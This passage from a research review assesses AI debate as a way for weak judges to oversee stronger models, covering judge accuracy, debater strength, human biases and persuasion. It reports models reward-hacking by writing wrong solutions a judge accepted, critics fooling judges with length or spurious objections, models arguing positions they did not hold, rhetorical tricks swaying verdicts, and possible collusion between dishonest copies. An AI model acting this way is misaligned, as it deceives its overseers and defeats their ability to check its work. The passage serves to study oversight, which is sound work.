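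Debate worked well in the two pairings with the widest gap in solving ability. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and right ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judges in those pairings also checked much less after the critic had spoken, and treated the objection as one more opinion to summarise. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and focuses on the judge's capability,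 which has to be above some threshold. The five pairings in the table are too few to separate these explanations.

### Whether stronger debaters inform or mislead

Irving and his co-authors expected better debaters to produce better verdicts, since a stronger opponent finds more flaws. Some evidence for this comes from a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, in which a researcher describes experiments led by Samuel Arnesen. Judges in those experiments became more accurate as debaters grew stronger, and other forms of oversight did not show this improvement. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that honesty gives debaters an advantage, though it did not measure whether judges reached the right verdict. It also found that, without special training, models could defend positions they didn't hold.

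The opposing worry is that debaters trained to win will learn to say whatever sways the judge, true or not. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model wrote solutions and, in a separate role, critiques of them. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

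Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising during training while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and it held up as training continued. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but an extra round of debate compensated for this.

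These results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, even against correct solutions, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably end this way unless designers restrict the players. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which training made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to fool the judge with spurious objections.

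Human judges also have biases that debaters can exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate between language models about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or heavy emphasis on early information. The tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six language models, so the effect might be smaller in typical debates. However, training a system to debate would also favour tricks that work, because it reinforces whatever won before.

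Models are already skilled at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) drew on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, though these were persuasion experiments rather than debates before a judge. A debate gives the honest side the same skill, which should help people more than a single persuasive adviser would. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports this for people. When several human judges combined their verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker language models showed no comparable gain from debate in most settings, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. Adding more of them as judges did not help.

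The weakest judges may do better if the two systems cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges were 6.3% more accurate on average with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% better with debate. But cooperation removes each model's incentive to expose the other's errors, and two copies of a dishonest model might agree on a false answer.

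Together, the experiments suggest that a stronger debater helps when it can point to an error that the judge can check, such as an input on which a program fails. Its extra skill is more dangerous when the judge has to rely on how convincing an argument sounds. Word limits reduce that danger, but an honest critic may need more than 150 words, the longest limit Kenton and colleagues tested, to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.
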